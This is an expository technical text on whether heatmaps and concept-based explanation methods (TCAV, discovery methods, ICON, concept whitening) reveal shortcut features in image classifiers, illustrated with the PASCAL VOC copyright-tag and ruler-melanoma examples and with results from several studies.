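The best-known case comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* studied two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a neural network, and the other was an older kind of model that computes statistics about small patches of the picture and passes them to a linear classifier. The two recognized horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model.

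To see what each relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides a model's output $f(x)$ among the pixels of the picture, so that each pixel $p$ gets a share $R_p$ and the shares add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Drawing the shares over the photograph makes a heatmap. The network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and its rider, while the older model's was brightest in the bottom left corner, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the makers of the benchmark had collected the pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and neither they nor the participants noticed the tags for many years.

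Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the heatmap by editing images. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the older model no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network. They suggest that earlier training on ImageNet had kept the network from relying on the tag, since ImageNet is larger and more varied and has related classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse.

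However, the network had its own shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers' software filled out the others by repeating the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes this usually produced a plain blue border, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. They found it with a second tool that groups similar heatmaps, so that a person can examine a whole group at a time.

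A heatmap could highlight the copyright tag even though nobody had listed "copyright tag" as a concept beforehand. But a heatmap only marks a place, and a person still has to recognise what is there and realise that it matters. That was easy for a line of text in a corner and much harder for a strip of blue next to a blue sky.

### How a missing concept misleads

Explanations in terms of concepts don't leave this step to the viewer, since they come with words attached. The words have to come from somewhere, and an invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a classifier calls a lesion malignant exactly when there is a ruler in the picture. Doctors photographed 80% of the large lesions with a ruler and 20% of the small ones. With 100 lesions of each size, the numbers are:

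| | With ruler | Without ruler | Called malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lesions | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Small lesions | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Suppose that an explanation method offers only two concepts, "size" and "colour", and that colour is unrelated to the ruler. The classifier calls light and dark lesions malignant equally often, but it calls large lesions malignant four times as often as small ones, so the method attributes the classifier's decisions entirely to size. This explanation passes a simple check, because the rule "large means malignant" gives the same answer as the classifier for 160 of the 200 pictures. It is also plausible, since doctors consider a lesion's size.

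But the classifier does not use size. It calls every lesion pictured with a ruler malignant and every lesion pictured without one benign, whether large or small. The 20 large lesions without a ruler show this, because a classifier that used size would call them malignant. They make up only a tenth of the collection, and someone who looked at typical pictures of large lesions would mostly see ones with rulers.

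A concept vector for "large" computed from these photographs would point partly towards "ruler", just as the vector for irregular streaks may point partly towards "melanoma".

The example illustrates a general argument:

1. A method scores each concept on a fixed list and reports the ones with the highest scores.
2. The feature that the network uses is not on the list.
3. Whatever the method reports is therefore something other than the feature that the network uses.

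If no listed concept correlates with the missing feature, all the scores may be low, so the researcher can at least see that something is missing. TCAV's significance test can reject every concept on the list, and ICON, covered in the next section, reports an unexplained share. But if a listed concept does correlate with the missing feature, as size does with the ruler, its high score gives the researcher no reason to look further.

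### Whether explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, with networks whose shortcuts they had planted. They used X-rays of knees, photographs of different dog breeds, and X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates bone maturity. They added a hospital's tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class.

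They then checked that the network had taken the bait. Write $\hat{y}(x)$ for the class that the network predicts for picture $x$, and $x \oplus s$ for the same picture with signal $s$ added. If the signal went with class $j$ in training, the spurious score is

$$\mathrm{SC}_{s,j} = P\big(\hat{y}(x \oplus s) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

This score is the share of pictures from other predicted classes that the network moves to class $j$ when someone adds the signal. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

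They examined three kinds of explanation: heatmaps from four methods, TCAV, and rankings of the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. To imitate a user who doesn't suspect a spurious correlation, they compared explanations of a network that relied on the planted signal with explanations of a normal network, using only pictures without the signal. If the two look alike, the explanation gives such a user no warning.

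TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them among the concepts to test, but it missed the blur even when they included it. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the clinical signs in an X-ray, they found no statistically significant difference between the scores for the spurious and normal networks. This differs a little from the ruler example, where the shortcut inflates the score of one listed concept. There may still have been a difference, but a user could not have detected the shortcut from these scores.

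The heatmaps usually marked the tag when the picture contained one, but they did so even for normal networks, which didn't use it. On a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical and two random photographs score almost 0, the normal networks' heatmaps scored between 0.41 and 0.81 when compared with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. On pictures without the tag, the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks were only weakly similar for three of the four methods. But users usually have only one network and no normal network to compare it with, and nothing in the spurious networks' heatmaps indicated a tag.

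Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told some of them about possible spurious signals and left the others uninformed. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
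|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who didn't know about the signals, every kind of explanation lowered the median rating of the spurious network from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, which falls short of rejecting it. Only people who knew about the signals and saw TCAV scores rejected the network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can confirm a suspicion about a visible signal but are unreliable for finding one that nobody suspects. If anything, the planted signals should have been easier to find than real shortcuts, because they predicted the class so strongly. The study tested only image networks and only one method that uses named concepts.

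### Where the list comes from

In practice, the list usually consists of concepts someone has already labelled. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines how the choice of example set affects the explanation. The researchers used the same methods to explain one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with two different example sets. One was ADE20k, with 19,733 pictures, and the other was Pascal, with 10,103. Both have labels for objects and their parts.

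The simplest method tested predicts the network's answer from the labelled concepts and reports those with the largest weights. With ADE20k, the explanation for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With Pascal, it included only "plaything" and "road". For "corn field", ADE20k gave "field", "plant", "sky" and "streetlight", whereas Pascal gave "tire", "sky", "dog", "water" and "signboard". Readers would easily reject some of these concepts, but a dog in a corn field is believable. About 12% of the Pascal pictures contain a dog, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k.

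A second method, which names each unit of the network after the concept it responds to most, was just as unstable. Of 123 units named using both datasets, 60 got very different names. One was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. A unit can respond to several things, so both names could be partly right, but Ramaswamy and colleagues report that the score for the other dataset's concept was usually too low to count as a match.

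For TCAV, they computed two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from each example set. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors averaged about 0.08, where 1 means that they point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Yet each vector was good at identifying examples of its concept within its own set. Activation space has so many dimensions that many different directions can separate the same two groups of pictures, so a vector's success at this is weak evidence that the network uses that direction.

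Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an example set that resembles the network's training data. This would keep explanations of a corn field from relying on dogs, which are rare in that data, but it would not help with the ruler. If rulers tend to appear with large lesions in the training data, they will also do so in a similar example set.

#### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

An explanation such as "it is a bathroom because there is a bathtub" suggests that the network first recognises the bathtub. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubted this, and compared how well a network can learn concepts, such as bathtub, with how well it can learn classes, such as bathroom. They trained linear classifiers to recognise each concept from a standard image network's activations, and scored them using a form of average precision that adjusts for how common each concept is, with higher scores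 being better.

The concepts that researchers generally use to explain scenes had a median score of 7.6%, compared with 37.5% for the scenes themselves. The gap was larger in a collection of bird photographs, where concepts scored 2.3% and species scored 65.9%. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that explained it ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". In a sample of ten scenes, every explanation contained at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene.

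They argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easier to learn than the class. Concepts that are harder to learn are a good reason to doubt an explanation, but they don't prove it wrong. Several unreliable clues can together give a reliable answer, so a network that is poor at recognising toilets, showers and bathtubs individually might still recognise bathrooms from weak evidence of all three. The comparison was also uneven, because the scene network was trained directly on the scenes, while the concepts had only a linear classifier on top of another network's activations. The very large gap for birds is harder to explain in these ways, and it suggests that the network recognises many species by something other than the listed concepts.

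#### How many concepts people can handle

One way to deal with missing concepts is to lengthen the list, and some methods use more than a thousand concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online, divided them into four groups, and asked them to predict which of four scenes the network would choose for a photograph. Three groups first looked for 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts in the photograph, while the fourth saw only example pictures for each scene.

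| Explanation | Concepts found | Time per picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

When shown more concepts, people took longer and overlooked more of them. Their predictions were barely better than those of people who had seen only examples, and results varied widely from person to person. When asked how many concepts they would want, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend no more than 32. This limits how many concepts an explanation can show a person, though a method could still score a thousand and display the top few.

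### Methods that find their own concepts

Discovery methods don't need a list of concepts chosen in advance. One of the earliest, ACE, cuts images into segments, groups the segments that produce similar activations, and treats each group as a concept. A person can then look at the segments in a group and name the concept. Later methods, including sparse autoencoders, use other mathematical techniques to find directions in activation space. Discovery methods could in principle find a concept for rulers even if no one had thought to look for it.

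Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, asked whether the discovered concepts account for what the network does. Such an explanation consists of some concepts for each class and a number for the importance of each concept. If it is faithful, they reason, one should be able to work out the network's output from it by simple addition. Let $h$ be the activations just before the final layer, $P_k(h; V_i)$ the amount of concept $k$ that the method finds in them, using the concept vectors $V_i$ for class $i$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ the importance of that concept. The reconstructed output for class $i$ is

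$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, P_k(h; V_i)$$

They convert the real and the reconstructed outputs into probabilities, $p_i$ and $\hat{p}_i$, and compute the average over the test pictures of

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left| p_i - \hat{p}_i \right|$$

This is the share of the probability that the explanation assigns to the wrong classes. The paper also reports the error in the outputs before they are converted to probabilities.

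The measure was tested on explanations whose relative quality was known in advance. It gave an error of 0 for a perfect explanation, made from the final layer's own values. The error rose to 0.862 when the importances were randomised, and to 0.883 when the concepts were randomised too. Two earlier measures failed this test. One gave random importances a perfect score because it never used the importances. The other, which first trains a small network to rebuild the activations from the concepts, scored completely random explanations as better than perfect ones.

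They then tested seven discovery methods, with five concepts per class, on a network that recognises 101 kinds of object:

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

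Even the best method put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes, and three did about as badly as random explanations or worse. Adding more concepts helped some methods, but others got worse or hardly improved. Kumar and Ahuja think one reason is that most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in pictures of that class, so the concepts fit other pictures poorly.

Some of this may be because the test is demanding. CRAFT agreed with the network's top class in 90.6% of cases, so its explanations contained information about the network, but its importance scores may not be on the right scale to be added up. The measure also applies only to the final layer. But a user who sees a list of concepts with importance scores will naturally assume that they add up to the network's answer, which is what the measure checks.

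The benchmark measures how much of the output the concepts account for, not whether they reveal shortcuts. A method could reproduce the outputs perfectly and still mislead, because someone has to name the concepts it finds. If a group of segments shows large lesions with part of a ruler at the edge, a dermatologist might well label it "large lesion" and overlook the ruler.

### Shortcuts that concept methods do find

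Defenders of concept methods can reply that the lists often work. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) describes a method that takes a picture a network has misclassified and searches for a small set of concepts that would correct the answer if added to or removed from the activations. The method uses a bank of 168 concepts but shows only the few with the highest scores, so the long list doesn't burden the user.

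To test the method, the researchers trained 20 networks to recognise five animals. In each network's training pictures, one animal always appeared with the same concept, such as dogs with snow. The dog-and-snow network recognised 76% of dogs in snow but only 12% of other dogs. The researchers then gave each network pictures without the concept and applied their method to 50 of its mistakes. On average, the method ranked the missing concept in its top three 95% of the time, compared with 4% for networks trained without the association. It still worked in most cases when only about 20% of the training pictures contained the concept. When the sensitivity score behind TCAV was applied to the same pictures one at a time, it ranked the concept in the top three less often than random choice would, though it was designed to be combined over many pictures.

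Abid and colleagues also removed the right concept from the bank. For dogs that always appeared with beds, the top five concepts without "bed" were "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard". They regard such names as useful hints, and here they are, because anyone who reads "headboard" will think of a bed. In the ruler example, the nearest listed concept is "size", which sounds like a complete answer and would not make anyone think of a ruler. With photographs of skin, the method sometimes proposed "water" or "ashcan", presumably because these vectors resembled some texture for which the bank had no name. They point out that a user can easily discard such suggestions, but this is only true when the suggestion is absurd.

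The method also needs examples that the classifier gets wrong. A hospital that tests its classifier only on its own photographs may have very few that show a large malignant lesion without a ruler, and those are the ones that would reveal the shortcut.

Discovery has also had some successes, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues found the blue borders by grouping heatmaps. The choice of pictures to examine can matter as much as the method. O'Mahony and colleagues studied a network trained on pictures in which squares tended to be on the left. They first looked at the six pictures with the highest output for "square", which all showed large squares, with no sign of a preference for the left. They then looked at six pictures with an output close to zero, which meant the network was undecided. Three of these showed other shapes, all on the left. Samples this small can only illustrate the problem,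 but researchers commonly name a unit from the pictures that activate it most, and here they would have named it "large square".

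## Entangled concepts, where one name covers several features

The label "large square" would have been too narrow for O'Mahony and colleagues' network because it leaves out position. An entangled concept vector is too broad, because it also responds to concepts other than the named one. TCAV uses the whole vector, so its score for the named concept includes the effect of everything else in the vector.

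Nicolson and colleagues define entanglement with the dot product. Let $v_{c_1}$ be the vector named after concept $c_1$, and take a second concept $c_2$ with its own example set. Write $a^+_{c_2}$ for the activations of an example that has $c_2$ and $a^-_{c_2}$ for those of an example that lacks it. The vector is entangled with $c_2$ if

$$a^+_{c_2} \cdot v_{c_1} > a^-_{c_2} \cdot v_{c_1} \quad \text{for every } a^+_{c_2} \text{ and } a^-_{c_2}$$

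The "red" vector is entangled with "triangle" if every picture with triangles lies further along it than every picture without them. Taken literally, this condition is too strict, because the classifiers behind concept vectors are typically right only 80–95% of the time, and most vectors would fail it even for their own concept. In practice, Nicolson and colleagues look at how the dot products are distributed and at the angle between two vectors.

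Averages can mislead too. If triangles in the example set are red more often than other shapes are, a vector that responds only to red will have a higher average for triangles. A fair comparison uses triangles and other shapes of the same colour.

### A calculation with red triangles

An invented network shows how entanglement affects TCAV. One of its layers has two units. The first is 1 if the object in the picture is red and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the object is a triangle and 0 otherwise. The rest of the network, $h(a) = a_2$, uses only the second unit, so colour has no effect on the output. The gradient of $h$ is $(0, 1)$.

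Suppose that in the example set 90% of the red objects are triangles, compared with 10% of the others. The simplest vector for "red" is the average activation of the red examples minus the average of the rest:

$$v_{\text{red}} = (1,\ 0.9) - (0,\ 0.1) = (1,\ 0.8)$$

The derivative of the output along this vector is

$$(0,\ 1) \cdot (1,\ 0.8) = 0.8$$

or about 0.62 if one first scales the vector to length one. The derivative is positive for every input, so the TCAV score for "red" is 1, the highest possible, in a network that ignores colour. The significance test wouldn't catch this, since it screens out only chance results. If triangles were equally common among red objects and others, the vector would be $(1, 0)$ and the derivative 0. The error therefore comes entirely from the example set.

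Researchers usually get the vector from a trained classifier instead of subtracting averages. To imitate the variation in real pictures, we can add random noise with variance 1 to each unit. A linear discriminant, a standard classifier of this kind, here divides each coordinate of the difference by the variance within the groups. That variance is 1 for the first unit and 1.09 for the second, where the mixture of triangles and other shapes adds 0.09. The vector is then about $(1, 0.73)$. The classifier uses shape because shape helps predict the colour when the colour signal is noisy.

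When the noise variance is only 0.01, the second coordinate falls to 0.08, because the classifier can then predict the colour almost entirely from the first unit. But the TCAV score is still 1, because it depends only on whether the derivative is positive. A very slight entanglement can therefore produce the highest possible score.

### Red triangles in a trained network

Nicolson and colleagues built a dataset called Elements to study entanglement in trained networks. Each picture contains four computer-drawn objects that vary in colour, shape and texture, and the network has to report which combinations are present, such as "striped triangles". The researchers trained networks on three versions of the dataset:

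- In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely.
- In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be green or blue.
- In the third, every red object was a triangle and every triangle was red.

The cosine of the angle between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, the two vectors were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

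They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which by definition depends only on stripes and shape. In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers, but in the second, "red" did too. Of the 5,000 test pictures, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network classified all of them correctly. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network is unlikely to use red and that the high score for "red" is misleading.

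The perfect result shows that the network doesn't need red, because a network that relied on red alone would have missed the green and blue striped triangles. But red could still have some influence. In the second version everything red is a triangle, so a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle would also make no mistakes. Showing the network red striped squares, which that version never contains, would test this. The TCAV score can't settle the question, since the invented network would also get a high score for red.

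The vectors for different colours pointed partly away from each other. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the network has built in the fact that an object can have only one colour, so that the "red" vector also means "not blue and not green". The effect was weaker in a version with six colours instead of three. But one would expect the same pattern from a layer that simply gives each of $n$ colours its own unit. Subtracting the overall average from the average for red gives $1 - 1/n$ on the red unit and $-1/n$ on all the others. The cosine between the vectors for two colours is then

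$$-\frac{1}{n-1}$$

which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. The negative similarity may therefore come from the way researchers construct the vectors, and is weak evidence about the network.

### Regular and irregular vessels in a melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues also tested a network they had trained to recognise melanoma in a public collection of skin photographs, where it reached an AUC of 0.91. For the concept vectors, they used a second collection, in which experts had labelled clinical signs as regular, irregular or absent. Nicolson's team labelled the rulers, dark corners and dark borders themselves.

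Classifiers trained with random photographs as the examples without the concept were right only 50–65% of the time for the clinical signs, when guessing would give 50%. Using photographs labelled "absent" instead raised this to 60–75%. For rulers, dark corners and dark borders, the accuracy was 80–90%.

Using the "absent" photographs as negatives caused a new problem. Nicolson and colleagues expected the vectors for regular and irregular vascular structures (visible blood vessels) to point away from each other, or at least to be less alike than vectors for unrelated signs. Instead, their cosine was 0.11, while the vector for regular vessels had a zero or negative cosine with every other concept. Several other pairs of opposites were also most similar to each other. The pattern disappeared when random photographs were the negatives, so they suspect that sharing negatives caused it. This makes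 sense, because both vectors partly represent the difference between having visible vessels and having none.

A cosine of 0.11 is a weak resemblance, but even a small shared part makes the explanation ambiguous. A high score for "irregular vascular structures" could mean that the network responds to the irregularity or to any visible vessels. One could also question whether the vectors should differ at all, since regular and irregular vessels are both vessels.

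The TCAV scores agreed with medical knowledge, but this did not show that the vectors represented the right concepts. Irregular signs scored high for melanoma, usually in every layer tested, much as in the study by Lucieri and colleagues. They also scored high with random negatives, where the classifiers were little better than guessing. Nicolson and colleagues declined to interpret either set of scores, and they list Lucieri and colleagues' study among those that could have benefited from the same checks.

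A more direct approach is to compare irregular vessels with regular ones. Yeh and colleagues describe such relative vectors, using brown and black hair as their example. A relative vector would remove what the two kinds of vessel share, but it could still point partly towards the diagnosis, as the vector for irregular streaks might.

### Different meanings in different layers and places

A concept has a separate vector in every layer, and these vectors can give contradictory results. In Elements, Nicolson and colleagues tested how "cross" affects the class "solid red squares". Crosses appeared to make the class more likely when tested in one layer and less likely when tested in the next, although classifiers could recognise the shapes with over 93% accuracy in both. In the melanoma network, a ruler appeared to raise the output for melanoma when tested in one layer and to lower it when tested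 in a later one.

To measure how often this happens, they checked whether the scores from different layers fell on the same side of the score for random vectors. Their measure is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of concepts and classes in an ImageNet network. The layers were evenly split in only 5.5% of cases for Elements and 2.1% for ImageNet, but at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest (a score of 0.5 or lower) in 23% and 14% of cases.

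Some disagreement is unavoidable. Two vectors in different layers would be equivalent if pushing the activations along the first always had the same effect as pushing along the second. Let $f$ turn the activations $a$ of the earlier layer into those of the later one. The condition for vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$f(a + u) = f(a) + v \quad \text{for every } a$$

Many networks contain units that turn negative values into zero and leave positive values unchanged. Adding 1 to −3 leaves such a unit's output unchanged, while adding 1 to 3 raises it by 1, so no single $v$ fits both inputs. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the condition holds only if $f$ is linear apart from a part that repeats exactly with every step along $u$, which they consider unlikely in practice.

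They speculate that the layers represent different parts of a concept. When they generated images to match their "car" vectors, the early layers produced box-like shapes and the later ones whole sections of cars. Each score therefore tested a different version of the concept, though all were labeled "car". They recommend computing vectors in several layers so that a researcher can at least see any disagreement.

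A vector can also include a location. In a convolutional network, each number in a layer's activations corresponds to a particular place in the picture, so a vector made from examples with stripes on the left can represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, the vector for stripes on the left scored high, while the score of the vector for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from those of random vectors.

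Researchers map where a vector is concentrated by measuring the length of the part that belongs to each location in the image. In the melanoma network, the map for "dark borders" was strongest at the top of the picture, which suggested that the vector represented borders there better than borders elsewhere. Flipping the example photographs at random made the classifier more accurate but hardly changed the map. The maps for the clinical signs were strongest in the centre, where the lesion is, as they should be, but a vector for any other property of the lesion would probably give the same map.

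### ICON

Probes and TCAV score one concept at a time. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that this is the root of the problem, because a score for one concept can absorb the contribution of any other that goes with it. Their method, ICON, asks how much of the variance in a layer each concept explains when all the concepts are considered together. It needs a few hundred inputs that weren't in the training data, with labels for every concept and for the outcome, which is what the network should predict. For each layer, it works as follows:

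1. Put the concepts, the outcome and the layer's units on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Find one weighted sum of the units and one weighted sum of the concepts and outcome that vary together as much as possible. The technique for this is partial least squares.
3. Subtract what these sums account for and find the next pair in what remains. Stop when a new pair would add less than 1%.
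4. For each pair, rank the concepts and the outcome by the size of their weights. Measure how much of the variance in the sum of units the first one explains, then how much the second explains beyond the first, and so on down the ranking.
5. Add up the results for each concept over all the pairs, as a share of the layer's total variance. Whatever is left is the unexplained share.

Let $\Delta_{i,k}$ be the extra variance that concept $k$ explains in the $i$-th sum of units, and let $\gamma_i$ be the list of factors that convert this sum back into the layer's units. Write $\mathrm{Var}(H)$ for the total variance of the layer, and count the outcome as one of the concepts. The importance of concept $k$ is

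$$\mathrm{Imp}(c_k) = \frac{\sum_i \|\gamma_i\|^2\, \Delta_{i,k}}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}$$

and if $\sigma^2$ is the unexplained share, then

$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

The ranking in step 4 deals with entanglement. In the invented network, suppose half the objects are red, which makes the correlation between "red" and "triangle" 0.8. When ICON is applied to the output with only these two concepts, "triangle" has the larger weight, so it comes first and explains all the variance. None is left for "red", which correctly gets 0.

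Rane and colleagues acknowledge that giving shared variance to the strongest contributor is a convention, because the data can't show which of two correlated concepts it belongs to. The convention works badly if the network uses both. Suppose the output is the sum of the two units, with "triangle" counting very slightly more. "Triangle" still comes first and gets about 90%, which leaves about 10% for "red", so someone looking for shortcuts might dismiss "red" even though it contributes almost as much to the output.

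ICON can also attribute variance to the outcome itself. This guards against crediting the network with concepts that merely correlate with the diagnosis, but real medical signs correlate with it too. If a network did recognise melanoma by irregular streaks, ICON might attribute much of the variance to "melanoma" and little to "irregular streaks". ICON is therefore better suited to finding shortcuts than to confirming that a network reasons as a doctor does.

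#### Tests with a planted artifact

Rane and colleagues tested ICON by inserting an artificial image of a microscope lens into photographs of skin lesions. They trained one network only on photographs without the lens. They then examined it with nine test sets, across which the share of melanoma photographs with the lens rose from 10% to 90% and the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. Since the lens never appeared in training, they took the lens's true importance in the last two layers to be zero.

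ICON gave the lens a score of less than 1% in both layers for all nine test sets. A probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation and reached 12%, while two kinds of concept vector gave high, erratic scores. Each percentage is a share of the total score for 18 variables (nine artifacts and nine diagnoses), so an equal division would give each variable 5.6%. The total excludes the unexplained share, which was about 80% or more in the hidden layers.

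The true value of zero is also an assumption. A network can respond to something it has never seen, for instance because a lens darkens the corners of the photograph. But this wouldn't explain why the probe's score rose, since only the test photographs changed, not the network.

ICON detected the lens in networks that had learned to use it. Across ten networks trained with the lens in 0% to 90% of the melanoma photographs, the lens's share at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. The early layers encoded the lens in both a clean network and one that had learned the shortcut, but the lens kept a large share up to the output only in the second.

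#### Simulated data and brain scans

For a test with known answers, Rane and colleagues simulated images whose contents depended on some of 100 labelled concepts and not on others. They measured each method's error as the share of importance that it assigned to the wrong variables, from 0 to 1. The median errors over 90 networks were:

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
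| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON was clearly better inside the network, but it still misplaced a third of the importance in one layer and more than a fifth in the next. At the output, a standard statistical method did slightly better than ICON. That method measures how much worse the prediction gets without a given concept.

ICON's main advantage was with irrelevant concepts. When their correlation with a relevant concept rose from 0 to 0.6, the probe's scores for them became 8 to 12 times as large, while ICON's hardly changed. The design favoured ICON in one respect, because the 15 concepts that affected the images were independent of one another, so whenever two labelled concepts were correlated, at least one was irrelevant. The simulation therefore didn't test a network that uses two correlated concepts, which is where the ranking is most likely to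 fail.

Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to brain scans. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, while a probe also highlighted several health-related concepts. They then trained a network on data in which sex was unrelated to drinking. Its accuracy was only 53.3%, close to chance, as one would expect if the first network had relied mainly on sex.

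A second network predicted people's ages to within 2.9 years on average. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in its output to age and less than 1% to a few other concepts combined, and left about 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age. Two further tests showed no sign that the network depended on the three concepts that only the probe had ranked highly.

The large share for age shows that the predictions track age, as intended, but not which features of the brain the network uses. The unexplained 22% could come from concepts missing from the list or from listed concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly, which ICON can't detect. Rane and colleagues can't yet separate the two. They add that ICON relies only on observing the network, so researchers should check any concept identified this way with a more direct test.

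### Other ways to separate concepts

The simplest remedy is to balance the example set. In the invented network, including triangles equally often among the red and non-red examples is enough. But suitable examples may be missing or scarce. The third version of Elements has no green triangles, and a hospital may have few photographs of harmless lesions with irregular streaks.

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) adds a module to the network that removes the correlations between the directions in a layer and aligns the layer's axes with named concepts. Chen, Bei and Rudin report that this doesn't reduce the network's accuracy. However, the method doesn't explain an existing network, because it alters the layer being studied.

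Yeh and colleagues also cite a finding that concepts can still carry information about one another after whitening, since removing correlations doesn't remove every kind of dependence. For example, if $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, then $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated, even though $x$ determines $x^2$.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde and colleagues, 2022) describes a different fault in concept vectors. A classifier's vector is the direction that best predicts the concept, which may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose one unit records redness plus a disturbance from the lighting, and another records only that disturbance. The best way to detect red is to subtract the second unit from the first, so the classifier's vector is $(1, -1)$. But redness doesn't change the second unit, so the direction of red is $(1, 0)$.

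They call their alternative a pattern-based vector. The form that Rane and colleagues tested is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. This removes the lighting problem, but the same calculation gave $(1, 0.8)$ for red triangles, slightly worse than the classifier's $(1, 0.73)$. *Navigating Neural Space* leaves separating correlated concepts to future work.

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), Erogullari and colleagues address that problem by adjusting the vectors after training so that they are at right angles. Rane and colleagues describe their example, from a collection of celebrity portraits. Beards and neckties appear almost only on men there, so the vectors for beards and neckties point in nearly the same direction. When the researchers used the "necktie" vector to edit faces with an image generator, it also added facial hair such as a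 moustache.

Making the vectors perpendicular doesn't guarantee that they are correct. If half the objects in the red-triangle example are red, the vector for "red" is $(1, 0.8)$ and the one for "triangle" is $(0.8, 1)$. Moving both apart equally until they are perpendicular gives $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which is correct. But keeping the "triangle" vector and subtracting from "red" its component along "triangle" also makes them perpendicular, and changes "red" to about $(0.22, -0.18)$. The derivative of the output along this vector is negative, so red would seem to count against triangles even though the network ignores colour.

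One can avoid vectors altogether by changing the concept in the picture and comparing the outputs. Yeh and colleagues describe a measure of this kind, the causal concept effect:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid do(c = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid do(c = 0)\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output, and $do(c = 1)$ means that the researcher adds the concept and changes nothing else. Painting objects red would not change the invented network's output, so the effect of "red" would be 0. Such changes are easy to make in computer-drawn pictures. For photographs, researchers often need an image generator, and one trained on the same photographs may add the moustache along with the necktie.

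### When concepts belong together

Some concepts are connected in the world as well as in the example set. Nicolson and colleagues say researchers shouldn't treat sky and blue as independent, for example. A vector for "sky" that was unrelated to blue might itself be a sign that something was wrong. In an ImageNet network, they found that the vectors most similar to "field" were "grass" and "earth", and those most similar to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Grass is part of what most people mean by a field, but the link between hedges and sidewalks came at least partly from the example set, where many hedges stood beside a path or road.

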